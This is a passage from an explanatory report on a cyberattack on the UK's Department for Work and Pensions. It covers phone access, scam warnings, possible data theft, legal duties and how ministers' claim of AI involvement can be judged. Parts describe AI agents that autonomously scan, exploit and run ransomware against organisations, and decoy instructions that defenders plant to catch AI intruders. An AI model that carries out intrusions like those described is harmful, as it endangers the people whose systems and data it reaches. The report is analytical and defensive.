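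These sums are small compared with a year's benefit, and someone who got through on the first day lost nothing. But the result is hard to defend, because both people did everything they could on the same days and only the disabled claimant lost money. The DWP could prevent such losses by accepting dated evidence of a failed call as the start of a claim.

### The phone lines

Bureau of AI cites a Guardian report that the government had seconded 600 civil servants to staff the phone lines by 30 November. Faisal described them as an extra 600 staff for the DWP's helplines. They therefore seem to have been moved from other work for the emergency, in addition to the usual call handlers. It is unclear from either account whether they came from the DWP or other departments, or how many were on shift at once.

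Their contribution was probably useful but small. At its 2024-25 rate, the DWP answers about 170,000 calls per working day. If each of the 600 took 30 calls a day, they could handle 18,000, adding roughly a tenth to normal capacity. Demand could easily have risen by more than that. If 2% of the people on Universal Credit had called on the same day, they would have made as many calls as the DWP normally answers in a day.

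How much the extra staff could help callers also depended on their experience. A new employee can explain that regular payments are continuing, which may be all many callers wanted to know. Correcting an award or tracing a missing payment takes training and access to the department's systems. If the new staff took the simple calls, experienced colleagues would have been free to handle the difficult ones.

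The DWP has not published waiting times for the outage, so the number of callers who gave up is unknown. Citizens Advice clearly expected that some callers would not get through, since it told both new PIP claimants and people reporting changes what to do in that case. The Universal Credit helpline is normally open from 8am to 6pm on weekdays, and Timms told people with payment problems to call during the helplines' normal hours. Anyone who noticed a missing payment on Friday evening might therefore have had to wait until Monday to report it.

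Moving services to the phone was hardest on people who rely on written messages, such as deaf claimants, who can usually write to staff in the journal. During the outage, Citizens Advice pointed people to a textphone number, video calls with a British Sign Language interpreter, and Relay UK, where an operator reads the caller's typed words aloud. These services make calls possible but don't reduce the time spent in the queue.

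### Warnings about scams

In its first notice, the DWP reminded people that it would never message them to ask for bank details or ask them to click on links. A day later it told customers to "remain vigilant to scams", as Inquisitr reported, and added that it never asks for personal or financial information by text or email. On 1 December, Young (2026) reported in *DWP cyber attack prompts warning over scam texts to claimants* that a finance expert had also warned that fraudsters might pose as the department.

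Fraudsters could exploit the outage without any stolen data. The attack was on the news every day, so a text telling people to confirm their bank details to receive a delayed payment would have sounded plausible. With 24 million people on a pension or benefit, texts sent to random British numbers would have reached many of them. Claimants also could not log in to their accounts to check a suspicious message. The warnings were therefore sensible, although neither the DWP's notice nor Citizens Advice's guidance mentions an actual case of fraud.

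The warnings covered texts and emails but contained little about phone calls, even though the DWP was itself calling self-employed claimants to ask about their income. A fraudster's call might begin much like a genuine case manager's. A claimant who heeded the warnings might have refused to answer and then been paid late. The safest response was to hang up and ring the helpline on a number from an official source, which added another call to the queue.

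## Finding out whether claimants' data was taken

By 7 December, eleven days after the DWP detected the attack, it had neither reported a theft of claimants' data nor ruled one out. Officials repeatedly said they had no evidence of a theft, but some of the affected systems held personal data, and the department has not published the results of its investigation.

### What officials said about the data

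In its first notice, on Friday 27 November, the DWP did not say whether the attack had affected anyone's data. The next day it said it had no evidence that the attack had compromised personal details, ABC News reported.

The department updated the notice on Sunday 29 November. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes the new wording: "At present, there is no evidence of customer data loss." The DWP added that it was still investigating "whether any information has been accessed or removed".

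On 30 November, Andy Burnham told MPs there was "no evidence at this point that personal data has been taken". Martin reported this the next day, and wrote that some of the affected systems held personal data and that it was unclear whether the attackers had compromised any of it. Lilian Greenwood mentioned the risk to personal data in her 7 December answer to Ann Davies, published by UK Parliament, but did not say what the investigators had found.

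These statements are consistent but cover different things. "Customer" is the DWP's word for a claimant, so the Sunday assurance leaves out staff. By "loss" the DWP probably meant to include copying, as "data loss" is common shorthand for it, even though copying a file leaves the original in place. Burnham's "taken" clearly includes copying, and "personal data" includes staff records, but an intruder can read a record without taking a file. The widest phrase, "accessed or removed", describes what the department did not yet know.

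### Why "no evidence" can mean little or a lot

"No evidence of loss" means that investigators have not found signs of a theft. That is true even before anyone has looked, so the statement's value depends on how thorough the search has been. Evidence against a theft would be a finding that makes one unlikely, such as complete network records showing that no large transfer left the systems.

As an invented example, suppose that attackers steal data in 30 out of 100 attacks like this one, and that a quick search over a weekend uncovers a fifth of those thefts, or six. Investigators would find nothing in the other 94 attacks, but data would have been stolen in 24 of them. Finding nothing would therefore reduce the chance of a theft only from 30% to about 26%. If a full investigation would uncover 95% of thefts, finding nothing would reduce the chance to about 2%. Burnham spoke four days after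 the DWP detected the attack, when the search was probably much closer to the quick search than to the full investigation.

An early assessment of a cyberattack can change, as it did at the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers to represent people who cannot afford them. In Parallel Parliament's copy of the Commons record, *Legal Aid Agency* (2025), the justice minister Sarah Sackman told MPs that the agency became aware of an attack on its online services on 23 April 2025. On 16 May the agency discovered that the attack was more extensive than it had thought, and it told the public on 19 May, 26 days after first becoming aware of it. The government has since confirmed that the incident "compromised personal data", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th January 2026* (2026). On the same timetable, the DWP would not have told the public about a more extensive attack until 22 December.

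The comparison is also reassuring in one respect, because the DWP disconnected its online services within hours of first noticing the attackers, while the Legal Aid Agency kept its services running for about three weeks. If the DWP's attackers had not copied any data before they were noticed, they had much less time to do so afterwards.

### Access and exfiltration

An intruder accesses data by opening or searching it, and exfiltrates it by copying it out of the system. The two overlap in practice, since someone who uses a stolen password to open a claimant's record in a web browser has already received its contents and can photograph the screen.

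The main difference is scale. A person reading records by hand might get through a few hundred in a night, but one copied database could contain millions. A simple program that opens records one after another falls in between. The scale may not matter to an individual claimant, because a violent former partner looking for an address needs only one record.

An intruder could also alter data, for example by replacing a claimant's bank details so that the next payment goes to someone else. The assurances about loss and theft do not cover alteration. A claimant would probably notice changed bank details sooner than copied data, because the payment would not arrive.

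### How investigators look for a theft

The DWP has not described its methods, but investigators in such cases usually start by preserving the evidence. They copy the logs, which are computers' records of their own activity, and take images of the disks and memory of suspect machines. They need to do this before anyone rebuilds the machines, because rebuilding can erase traces of the attack. This puts them in some conflict with the people trying to restore services.

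Once investigators know which accounts and machines the attackers used, they know where to look for a theft. Access logs show what those accounts did. A case manager might open a few dozen claims in a day, so an account that opened 5,000 overnight would stand out, as would a single request for every row in a database. But many systems keep less detailed logs. Some record who logged in but not which records they opened. A website may also use one shared account to fetch data for all its users, so the database's log shows millions of requests from the website but not who made each one.

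Investigators must also distinguish the attackers' activity from that of employees who look at records without permission. In April 2026, according to UK Parliament, the DWP minister Andrew Western told MPs that 227 of the department's 94,876 employees (about one in 420) had a disciplinary case for unauthorised access that was open or had closed in the previous year, and that the department had dismissed seven of them. An unusual search on a staff account in November could therefore have come from an attacker with a stolen password or from an employee misusing their access.

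Investigators can next look for staged files. Attackers who want a lot of data often gather it in one place, compress it and encrypt it before sending it out. Even if they delete the resulting file, the disk may still hold fragments of it or a record of its name, size and creation time. The size gives investigators an idea of how much the attackers collected.

Records of outgoing traffic can show whether the file left the network. They normally list the time, destination and number of bytes for each connection, but not the contents, which are usually encrypted. If a 3-gigabyte archive appeared on a compromised server and a 3-gigabyte transfer to an unfamiliar address followed ten minutes later, that would be strong evidence of theft.

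Theft of basic details is harder to spot than theft of documents because there is less data to send. A name, address, National Insurance number and bank account might take up 500 bytes, or about 4 gigabytes for all 8.4 million people on Universal Credit. An ordinary 100-megabit connection could send that in under six minutes. Spread over two weeks, it would be 300 megabytes a day, which would be hard to notice in the traffic of a website that millions of people use. At 5 megabytes per person, scanned medical evidence for a million PIP claimants would take more than four days to send over the same connection.

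Investigators also watch the websites where criminals sell stolen data or threaten to publish it. Sellers often post a sample, which the DWP could compare with its own records. Fake offers are common, and some sellers repackage data from older thefts. No group had claimed the attack by 29 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026). Three days without a claim is weak evidence that no data was taken, because extortion gangs often negotiate privately for weeks before naming a victim, and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to announce the theft.

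A scam message is weak evidence that a claimant's data was taken, since fraudsters can send one without any stolen data. A message that correctly gave the claimant's payment amount and the name of their case manager would be more worrying.

### What could leave the question open

Organisations often delete logs after a few months to save space. If the attackers got in before the oldest surviving log, investigators cannot reconstruct the first part of the intrusion. Attackers with an administrator's privileges can also delete or edit logs. The usual protection is to send a copy of each entry immediately to a separate server, where the main system's administrators cannot alter it. A gap in the local logs would then be visible and could suggest tampering.

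The department's older software may make it particularly difficult to tell what was taken, because systems written decades ago did not always record who read what. It is not known whether the attackers reached any system without these records.

The investigation may therefore not establish whether data was taken. For example, the DWP might find that an intruder had access to a database for six hours but be unable to tell whether they copied it. Organisations in that position often warn everyone whose details were in the database, because a false alarm does less harm than leaving real victims unaware.

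### What the DWP holds

The DWP holds records on the 24 million people who receive a pension or benefit, as well as on former claimants, claimants' partners and children, and people from abroad who have applied to it for a National Insurance number. The table sets out the main kinds of information in these records and the harm a thief could do with each. Nobody has shown that the attackers obtained any of this information.

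| Information | Why the DWP holds it | Possible harm if stolen | Can the person change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account details | To make payments | Fraudulent direct debits; more convincing scam calls | Yes, by switching accounts |
| National Insurance number | To identify people and check their contributions | Impersonation, especially alongside a date of birth and address | Very rarely; it is normally for life |
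| Health information | To decide disability and sickness benefits | Blackmail, discrimination, embarrassment | No |
| Household information | To work out Universal Credit and other means-tested benefits | An abuser could find a former partner; criminals could find frail people living alone | Only by moving or through changes in the family |

Bank details are among the less damaging items to lose, although they attract the most public concern. Nobody can withdraw money with just an account number and sort code, and banks refund fraudulent direct debits. Losing health information can do more lasting damage. A PIP claim form covers whether someone can wash, use the toilet and cope with other people, and many claimants will have told the DWP things they have not told their families.

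Different kinds of stolen information are more useful to a thief together. Someone who knows a claimant's condition, payment date and last four bank digits can pass as a DWP official on the phone much more easily than someone who knows only one of these.

### What the law requires

The UK GDPR, the main UK data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An intruder who only reads a record has therefore caused a breach.

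The organisation must report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the independent data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must report without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, including weekends. If the DWP became aware of a breach when it detected the attack late on Thursday 26 November, its deadline was late on Sunday 29 November.

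The DWP could argue that the 72 hours had not yet started. Under regulators' guidance, an organisation is considered aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and it can carry out a short investigation first. The department said publicly that it had found suspicious activity but no evidence of data loss. Its argument is weaker if it already knew that an intruder had reached a system containing claimants' records, because that would be unauthorised access whether or not any data was taken.

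Reporting anyway would have been sensible. The law allows an organisation to send what it knows and add details later, so an early report commits it to very little. If it reports late, it must give reasons for the delay.

Loss of access to personal data can also count as a breach, even if nobody has read or copied it. The usual example is a hospital that cannot open patients' records during an attack and has to cancel operations. Universal Credit claimants could not see their journals for most of a week, although the DWP still had the data and staff may have been able to use it. Routine maintenance doesn't count, because security has not failed. The DWP chose to close its website, but in response to an attack, so the shutdown is harder to dismiss as maintenance. People who could not start a new claim are a different case, because they lost access to a service rather than to information about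 themselves.

An organisation must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. A leak of medical histories or of the addresses of people hiding from an abuser would almost certainly meet this test. The organisation is exempt in some cases, for instance if strong encryption makes the data useless to the thief. If contacting everybody individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

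The Legal Aid Agency published a notice instead of writing to every client because some of its addresses were out of date and the letters could have caused another breach, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Legal Aid Agency*. The DWP would have the same problem with former claimants, since a letter about their benefits could reveal a past illness to whoever now lives at the address. The department could reach current Universal Credit claimants through their journals, which would be safer than sending a text because many people would reasonably take a text for a scam.

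### The regulator's role

It is unclear whether the DWP reported the attack to the ICO or whether the regulator has commented on it. The department's first notice did not mention the regulator, but organisations do not always announce that they have reported a breach.

In July 2025, sixteen months before the attack, the ICO wrote to Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, asking the government to do more to prevent data breaches in the public sector (ICO, *Stopping Data Breaches in Government*, 2025). The letter followed the disclosure that the Ministry of Defence had leaked details of Afghans who had worked with Britain. An employee's mistake with a spreadsheet caused that leak, so the remedies for it would have done little against a deliberate attack.

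If there was a breach at the DWP, the ICO would examine whether the department's security had been appropriate to the risk. A successful attack does not prove that the security was inadequate. The ICO can demand information, issue a reprimand, order improvements or impose a fine. It usually prefers to reprimand public bodies, because a fine takes money from public services and returns it to the Treasury. Claimants can also complain to the ICO, whose job includes investigating complaints about breaches, as the minister Ian Murray explained in Parallel Parliament's *5CA* (2025) after a breach involving the chat platform Discord.

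The public may not learn that an incident was reported to the ICO until much later. The Cabinet Office listed eight such incidents in its annual report for 2024-25, and when an MP asked for details, a minister published the types of data recorded on the notification forms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025). An MP could ask the DWP the same question, although McFadden has declined to promise a full account of the attack.

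Claimants could also make a freedom of information request. In July 2026 the ICO ruled that the DWP could refuse a request about its data breaches since June 2022 because answering would cost too much, but criticised the department for replying late (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2026). A request about a single attack should be cheap enough to answer. The DWP could still withhold details that might help criminals, and the law exempts information that came from GCHQ, which includes the NCSC.

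## Judging the claim that AI was used, and who was behind the attack

On Monday 30 November, four days after the DWP detected the attack, Andy Burnham and Pat McFadden told MPs that AI tools had enabled it. This is probably true in the loose sense that the attackers used AI at some stage, since both criminals and state-backed hackers were using it by then. It is much less certain that an AI system carried out the break-in itself, and the government has not said that one did. It also has not named a suspect or published evidence that outsiders could check.

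### What ministers said on 30 November

Burnham made the claim to the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He first said that "the speed and nature of the activity" when the attack came to light "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, Martin reported, he said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". The second statement sounds final, although the first left room for doubt.

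Downing Street was more cautious in writing. Its press release that afternoon, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), reported Burnham as saying that investigations were ongoing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that AI tools were used. McFadden told the Commons later that day that "we believe" it was a deliberate and malicious attack enabled by AI tools, as quoted in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026).

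Burnham's word "confirming", which he said aloud partway through an answer, was stronger than the wording of the press release and McFadden's statement, which both left room for doubt. In government press language, "confirm" often means only "say officially", and Burnham may have meant no more than that. McFadden spoke after him and still said "believe", so there is no sign that proof arrived during the afternoon.

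KBY Technologies noted that the DWP's own notice, last updated the day before, did not mention AI. The government has not named the AI tools or said who concluded that the attackers had used them. The source of that conclusion matters because the DWP's security staff, a private contractor and the NCSC would each have different evidence. According to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), its assessors combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. British intelligence analysts use a shared scale of probability, on which "likely" means 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. The verbs ministers used are not on that scale, so they give little idea of how confident the analysts were.

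Burnham and McFadden also had reasons to emphasise AI. Burnham was using the same committee session to propose international rules for it, and McFadden's department looks less careless if its attackers had a powerful new tool. These motives are a reason to ask for the evidence behind the claim, though they don't make it false.

### How much speed proves

Many of the AI-assisted attacks reported to the NCSC in the autumn of 2026 involved what it calls "agentic offensive frameworks". Developers wrote this software for red teaming, in which an organisation has specialists attack its own systems to find weak points. A framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking programs. The model chooses a program to run, such as a scanner that lists the services on a server, then uses the output to choose the next step. It repeats this until it gets in or runs out of options.

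The NCSC says these frameworks work faster than people without them, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Burnham's description fits this pattern. If someone ran one of these frameworks against the DWP's systems, the department might see a burst of rapid activity like the one it noticed on a Thursday night.

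However, conventional automated tools can be just as fast. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a few hundred bytes of code with no AI in it, infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet in about ten minutes. More recently, the security company Darktrace saw attackers exploit a vulnerable cloud system less than two minutes after it went live. Darktrace cites this in a discussion of AI threats, but the simple scripts that attackers have used for decades to scan the internet for one known flaw could do the same.

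The value of speed as evidence of AI depends on how often attacks without AI are also fast. Suppose that 90% of AI-driven attacks look fast to the defender, and so do 60% of attacks without AI. For an investigator who started at a 50% chance of AI, seeing a fast attack would raise that to only 60%. These numbers are made up, but the real share of attacks without AI that look fast can't be small, because almost every serious attacker automates something.

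The speed Burnham described may also have come only at the end of the attack, after the attackers had got in by hand. An AI framework could equally have found the way in before people took over. A slow attack would not have ruled out AI either, since using a chatbot to write a convincing email to a member of staff leaves no trace of unusual speed.

"Nature" might be the more important part of Burnham's phrase. He did not explain what he meant by it, but it could refer to any of several traces that would be better evidence than speed.

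### Traces that would be stronger evidence

The most useful sign of AI in the logs would be an intruder that was both fast and adaptable. A script is fast but follows a fixed plan, so it normally fails or moves on when a server returns an error its author did not expect. A person can work out what the error means, but needs time to read it, think and type. A language model can do it in seconds. If a server returned an unusual error and the intruder sent a corrected request five seconds later, that would be hard for either a person or a script to do, and harder still on forty machines at once, all night.

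If 70% of AI-driven attacks showed this pattern and only 5% of others did, the same investigator would go from 50% to about 93% confident that the attack was AI-driven. A large team with good tools might produce a similar pattern. The pattern is also visible only if the logs record the content of requests and not just their number. The DWP would have had to keep such logs and search them within four days to support what ministers said on the Monday.

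Generated code is another possible trace of AI use. Programs written by language models often have tidy comments on every step and careful error handling, which criminals writing for themselves tend to skip. Occasionally the attacker leaves in a remark that the model addressed to its user. Darktrace identified one piece of malicious software, used in attacks on a flaw called React2Shell, as AI-generated. But generated code shows only that someone used a model to write it. That person may have done so months earlier and sold the code to the attacker. Attackers can also delete the comments, and plenty of human programmers write tidy code.

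Investigators would learn more from finding parts of the framework itself. An agent working from a machine inside the network may leave behind its settings, its notes on what it has tried or the instructions its operator gave it. Defenders can also set traps by planting instructions in a decoy system for any language model that reads them to do something harmless but recognisable. A person would ignore these instructions and a conventional scanner would not understand them, so an intruder that followed them would almost certainly be an AI agent. There is no public sign that the DWP had such traps.

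The best evidence would come from the company that runs the model. It may have a record of the whole exchange, including what the attacker asked for, which steps the model took and how often a person intervened. To find that record, the company would need a detail to search for, such as the time of a command or an unusual file name from the DWP's systems.

Such records may not exist in this case. Martin reported that the NCSC attributes the rise in attacks largely to frameworks that run on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where its developer cannot see how it is used. A reseller sells unauthorised access to a commercial model, so the company's records may identify only the reseller's account. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. The Prime Minister's Office said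 the calls covered AI research and its risks, and it did not mention records of the attack.

### AI that helps people and AI that carries out an attack

"AI-enabled" could describe very different attacks. At one end, a person does the hacking and uses a chatbot to write scripts or explain error messages. In the middle, a person picks the target and approves the important steps while an AI framework does most of the searching. At the other end, a person starts an AI agent, which then carries out the whole attack unsupervised, from the first scan to the final theft or damage.

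The government's claim is easiest to believe if it means only that the attackers had some help from a chatbot, since it would be more surprising if capable attackers in November 2026 had used no AI at all. In that case we can learn little about AI from the attack, because the same people could probably have done it without the chatbot, only more slowly. If an AI agent ran the attack, however, attackers would no longer need much skilled labour, and a small group could attack hundreds of organisations at once for the price of the computing.

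Documented cases show that the more autonomous versions are possible. In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be backed by the Chinese state. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved between machines and analysed what they found. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number.

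Anthropic could publish these estimates because the attackers used its model, Claude, and the company could read their instructions. It also reported that Claude sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security specialists criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical details that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Even so, it gave far more information than the British government has given about the DWP attack.

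In 2026, researchers said they had found the first ransomware campaign that an AI agent ran from start to finish, according to Assured's *Weekly Cyber Briefing 10.07.2026* (2026). The attacker, which they named JadePuffer, broke in through a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and then mapped the systems it had reached. An autonomous attack on the DWP would therefore have had a precedent.

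Many real attacks probably combine work by AI and by people. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that, according to the NCSC, some recent attacks had caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity by AI agents or people. If the DWP attack was mixed in this way, calling it "AI-enabled" would be accurate but would not show who or what did the important parts.

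Outside commentators have had little evidence to go on. Louis Mosley of the data-analysis company Palantir called the attack a wake-up call and said that AI models find vulnerabilities faster than defenders can catch them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Palantir has more than £600 million of contracts with the NHS, the Ministry of Defence and police forces, so it could profit if the government spends more on technology. Mosley's point is about AI in general and would hold even if the DWP's attackers had not used it. KBY Technologies, an IT news site, was more sceptical. It listed the use of AI as "stated, not shown" and advised IT teams to read the label as a statement about speed, not about a new kind of attack. That is a fair reading of Burnham's words, but KBY had not seen the DWP's evidence either.

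### The NCSC's figures and warnings

On 24 November, two days before the DWP detected the attack, the NCSC published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. It said that none of the weaknesses the attackers were exploiting was new, and that their AI agents used hacking programs a typical attacker already had. But in the agency's view, attackers could now find mistakes faster. An AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

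Attacks using AI were already becoming common, which makes the government's claim more plausible. But AI is a weaker excuse for the DWP, because the NCSC said that organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following established good practice. If the attack was typical, the attackers probably got in through something the department could have fixed.

McFadden has argued that publishing too much detail could help future attackers. That is a good reason not to reveal how these attackers got in, at least until every department has closed the same gap, but a weaker reason not to name the tool. The NCSC had just publicly named six such frameworks in its warning: Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. The government might still not want the attackers to know what it had recognised.

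Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The November total must therefore have been more than six times the monthly average from May to October. The NCSC dates the rise from September, so two of those six months should already have been above normal, which would put November even further above the normal level.

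Burnham did not give the underlying counts, so the size of the jump is hard to interpret. His statement would be true if such reports to the NCSC had risen from two a month to 13 in November, or from 50 a month to more than 300.

The NCSC may also have counted reports rather than attacks. Constantin wrote that the agency had "logged" the attacks, but Burnham spoke of reports coming in from public bodies and companies. Reports can rise without a rise in attacks, because a victim has to notice the attack, suspect AI and decide to tell the agency. The NCSC's publicity in November encouraged all three. Someone who read the names of six frameworks on the 24th could search their logs and, the next day, report an attack from October. One campaign against 40 companies might also produce 40 reports.

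Burnham did not say who decides that an attack is AI-assisted, or how. If the NCSC accepts the victim's word, the count partly measures how much people are talking about AI. If its own specialists check each case for traces of an agent, the count is more reliable but probably too low, because they would miss attackers who used AI only to prepare. The figure would be easier to assess if the agency published its definition and the total number of attacks for the same months.

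When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials pointed to the many flaws that software companies were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. But by 24 November the NCSC was describing a rise that had begun in September. The reports may have arrived late, the agency may have finished its review before the pattern was clear, or attackers may have moved to AI tools without carrying out many more attacks in total.

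According to ABC News, Horne also said the UK would probably face AI-enabled attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, as criminals and states including China and Russia made more use of AI. The headline on the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gave the timeframe as "within two years", and the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Computer Weekly reported the forecast in more detail, saying attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across the country's critical infrastructure.

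The UK counts government among its critical infrastructure sectors, so a confirmed AI-enabled attack on the DWP would be an early example of what Horne described. A single attack would not fulfil the forecast of exploitation "at scale", which requires many. The department's many ageing applications also resemble the technology he was worried about, although nobody has shown that the attackers used them. Horne's warning continued an existing NCSC assessment, since the agency had already reported that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027.

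On 1 December, the day after Burnham's statement, the NCSC took a more urgent tone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Despite its title, the post is compatible with the agency's advice a week earlier that AI tools gave attackers no new capability. The earlier post was about attacks that had already happened, many of them using cheap models, while the later one was about what the most advanced models can do. Neither post shows which kind of model the DWP's attackers had.

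### Canada and the European Commission

Canada made a similar claim on the same day as Burnham. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer said that the government had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over the past several weeks, which "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". KBY Technologies compared the two governments' statements and found the Canadian wording more careful. Canada's "appears" is about as tentative as Downing Street's "suggested" and much weaker than "confirming".

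The Canadian statement did not name the departments affected. The Register, as summarised by KBY, reported that the foreign minister, Anita Anand, had confirmed the attack and that the first target was New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL), which companies use to apply for import and export permits. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, detected the activity on 25 November, a day before the DWP detected its own attack. The government took NEXCOL offline and restored it on 28 November. Officials did not say whether the attackers had stolen data from it.

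If NEXCOL was the first target and the ministry noticed the activity on 25 November, it is unclear why the government spoke of "several weeks" five days later. Investigators may have traced the activity to an earlier start, or found signs of it in other departments. The government also warned that some public web pages might go offline while it installed security patches. This suggests it was fixing known flaws, which would match the NCSC's account of how these attacks work, but organisations often hurry to install patches after any kind of attack.

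Martin wrote that Artex, the framework getting the most attention at the time of the NCSC's warning, was "reportedly" behind an October 2026 attack that compromised the European Commission. According to KBY, the Commission has not said which AI tools its attackers used, and neither has the Canadian government, so the Commission has not confirmed the link to Artex.

Three such cases in two months make the British claim more believable, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Britain and Canada share intelligence closely, so both statements could rest on one agency's view of what AI-driven activity looks like. Each government has also asked the public to take its word. Nobody has published evidence that the same people carried out the attacks. The DWP and NEXCOL attacks happened in the same week, which suggests a link, but many attackers were running the same cheap software at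 the time, so the timing could easily be a coincidence.

Finding the same framework in two places would not settle who was behind the attack either, because different attackers can use the same tool. Martin reported an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

### How the UK decides who was responsible

Attribution can mean identifying the computer an attack came from, the people who operated it, or the government or gang they worked for. The public is usually interested only in the last, which is the hardest to establish. Attackers often connect to the victim through a computer they have hacked or rented under a false name, so investigators have to trace the connection back through several countries, sometimes without help from the local police.

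Investigators also compare the attack with earlier ones. Hacking groups tend to reuse software, web addresses and habits, such as working office hours in a particular time zone. Each of these clues can mislead, because groups buy tools from one another and some deliberately imitate a rival. Intelligence agencies may have better sources, such as intercepted messages or an informant, but citing them publicly could expose them.

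AI tools make some of the usual clues to an attacker's identity less useful. An agent works through the night, so its hours of activity don't show where its operator lives. It also writes fluent English, even if its operator speaks none. If hundreds of attackers use the same framework, their methods look alike. The law firm Mishcon de Reya has warned that an attacker once dismissed as low-risk may now be considerably more dangerous than their profile suggests. A sophisticated attack on the DWP would therefore be weaker evidence that a foreign state was responsible than it would have been a few years ago.

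Using AI can also make an attacker easier to identify, because the owner of a commercial model has a record of the attacker's requests and perhaps a payment method. Motive is still a useful clue too. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would help hostile actors work faster and on a larger scale but was unlikely to fundamentally change what they want, so someone who steals bank details to sell is still probably a criminal rather than a state.

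Before the UK publicly blames a foreign state, the NCSC normally gives a technical judgement and its confidence in it, and ministers decide whether to announce it. They have to consider the diplomatic consequences, the risk to secret sources and whether allies will make the same accusation at the same time. If the suspects are criminals, the police may prefer to say nothing until they can make arrests. The government may therefore wait some time before telling the public who it knows, or strongly suspects, was responsible.

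Past cases suggest that it could take many months to name the attacker. The NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, and the UK blamed the Russian military for it in February 2018. The Electoral Commission found intruders in its systems in October 2022, and the government attributed the attack to a group linked to the Chinese state 17 months later, in March 2024. *Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident* (Sackman, 2026) still referred only to "criminals" almost 18 months after the agency first noticed the 2025 attack on it. Given these cases, it is normal that no suspect has been named within two weeks of the DWP attack, and this does not mean that the investigation has failed.

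### What is known about the attackers

McFadden declined to name an attacker on 30 November and said attribution would take time, Constantin reported. Press reports from the first days of December do not mention a claim of responsibility. An anonymous claim would not have proved much, since criminals sometimes take credit for other people's attacks.

Past incidents give a rough idea of who attacks British institutions. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report of a lecture by Horne from the defence think tank RUSI, says that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. Computer Weekly gave the period as January to May 2026, which would make the monthly rate more than twice as high but would not change the share that the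 agency linked to states.

Horne made a similar point about the most serious incidents of all kinds. He said in Glasgow earlier in 2026 that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and now traced most of them to hostile governments (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026).

The 75% figure for infrastructure is a poor guide to the chance that a state attacked the DWP, because it includes organisations such as power and telecoms companies, which foreign states have reason to explore in case of a future conflict. The DWP is unusually attractive to thieves because it holds the bank details of millions of people and pays out more than £1 billion a working day. The attack on the Legal Aid Agency, which also held sensitive records about large numbers of people, is probably a closer comparison, and the government blames that attack on criminals.

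The public evidence about the attack is consistent with either a state or a criminal gang. A state might want to find particular people in the benefit records or to test how well Britain copes without an essential service, while a gang might want a ransom or data to sell. The department's quick shutdown could have interrupted either of them before their aim became clear. A ransom demand would point towards criminals, but nobody has reported one. The use of AI does not help distinguish between them, because both kinds of attacker now have it.

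## The reviews, the proposed law and the political dispute

On 30 November, the day they first blamed AI tools for the attack, ministers announced three reviews and an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for providers of essential services. They set no deadline for the reviews. The amendment only commits the government to reviewing whether the Bill's rules should cover government departments. Pat McFadden declined to promise MPs a full account of the attack.

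### What each review covers

McFadden listed the reviews in the Commons, and Downing Street published its own list the same afternoon. The table compares the two lists. McFadden's is taken from KBY Technologies' summary of The Register's report, and Downing Street's is from the Prime Minister's Office press release.

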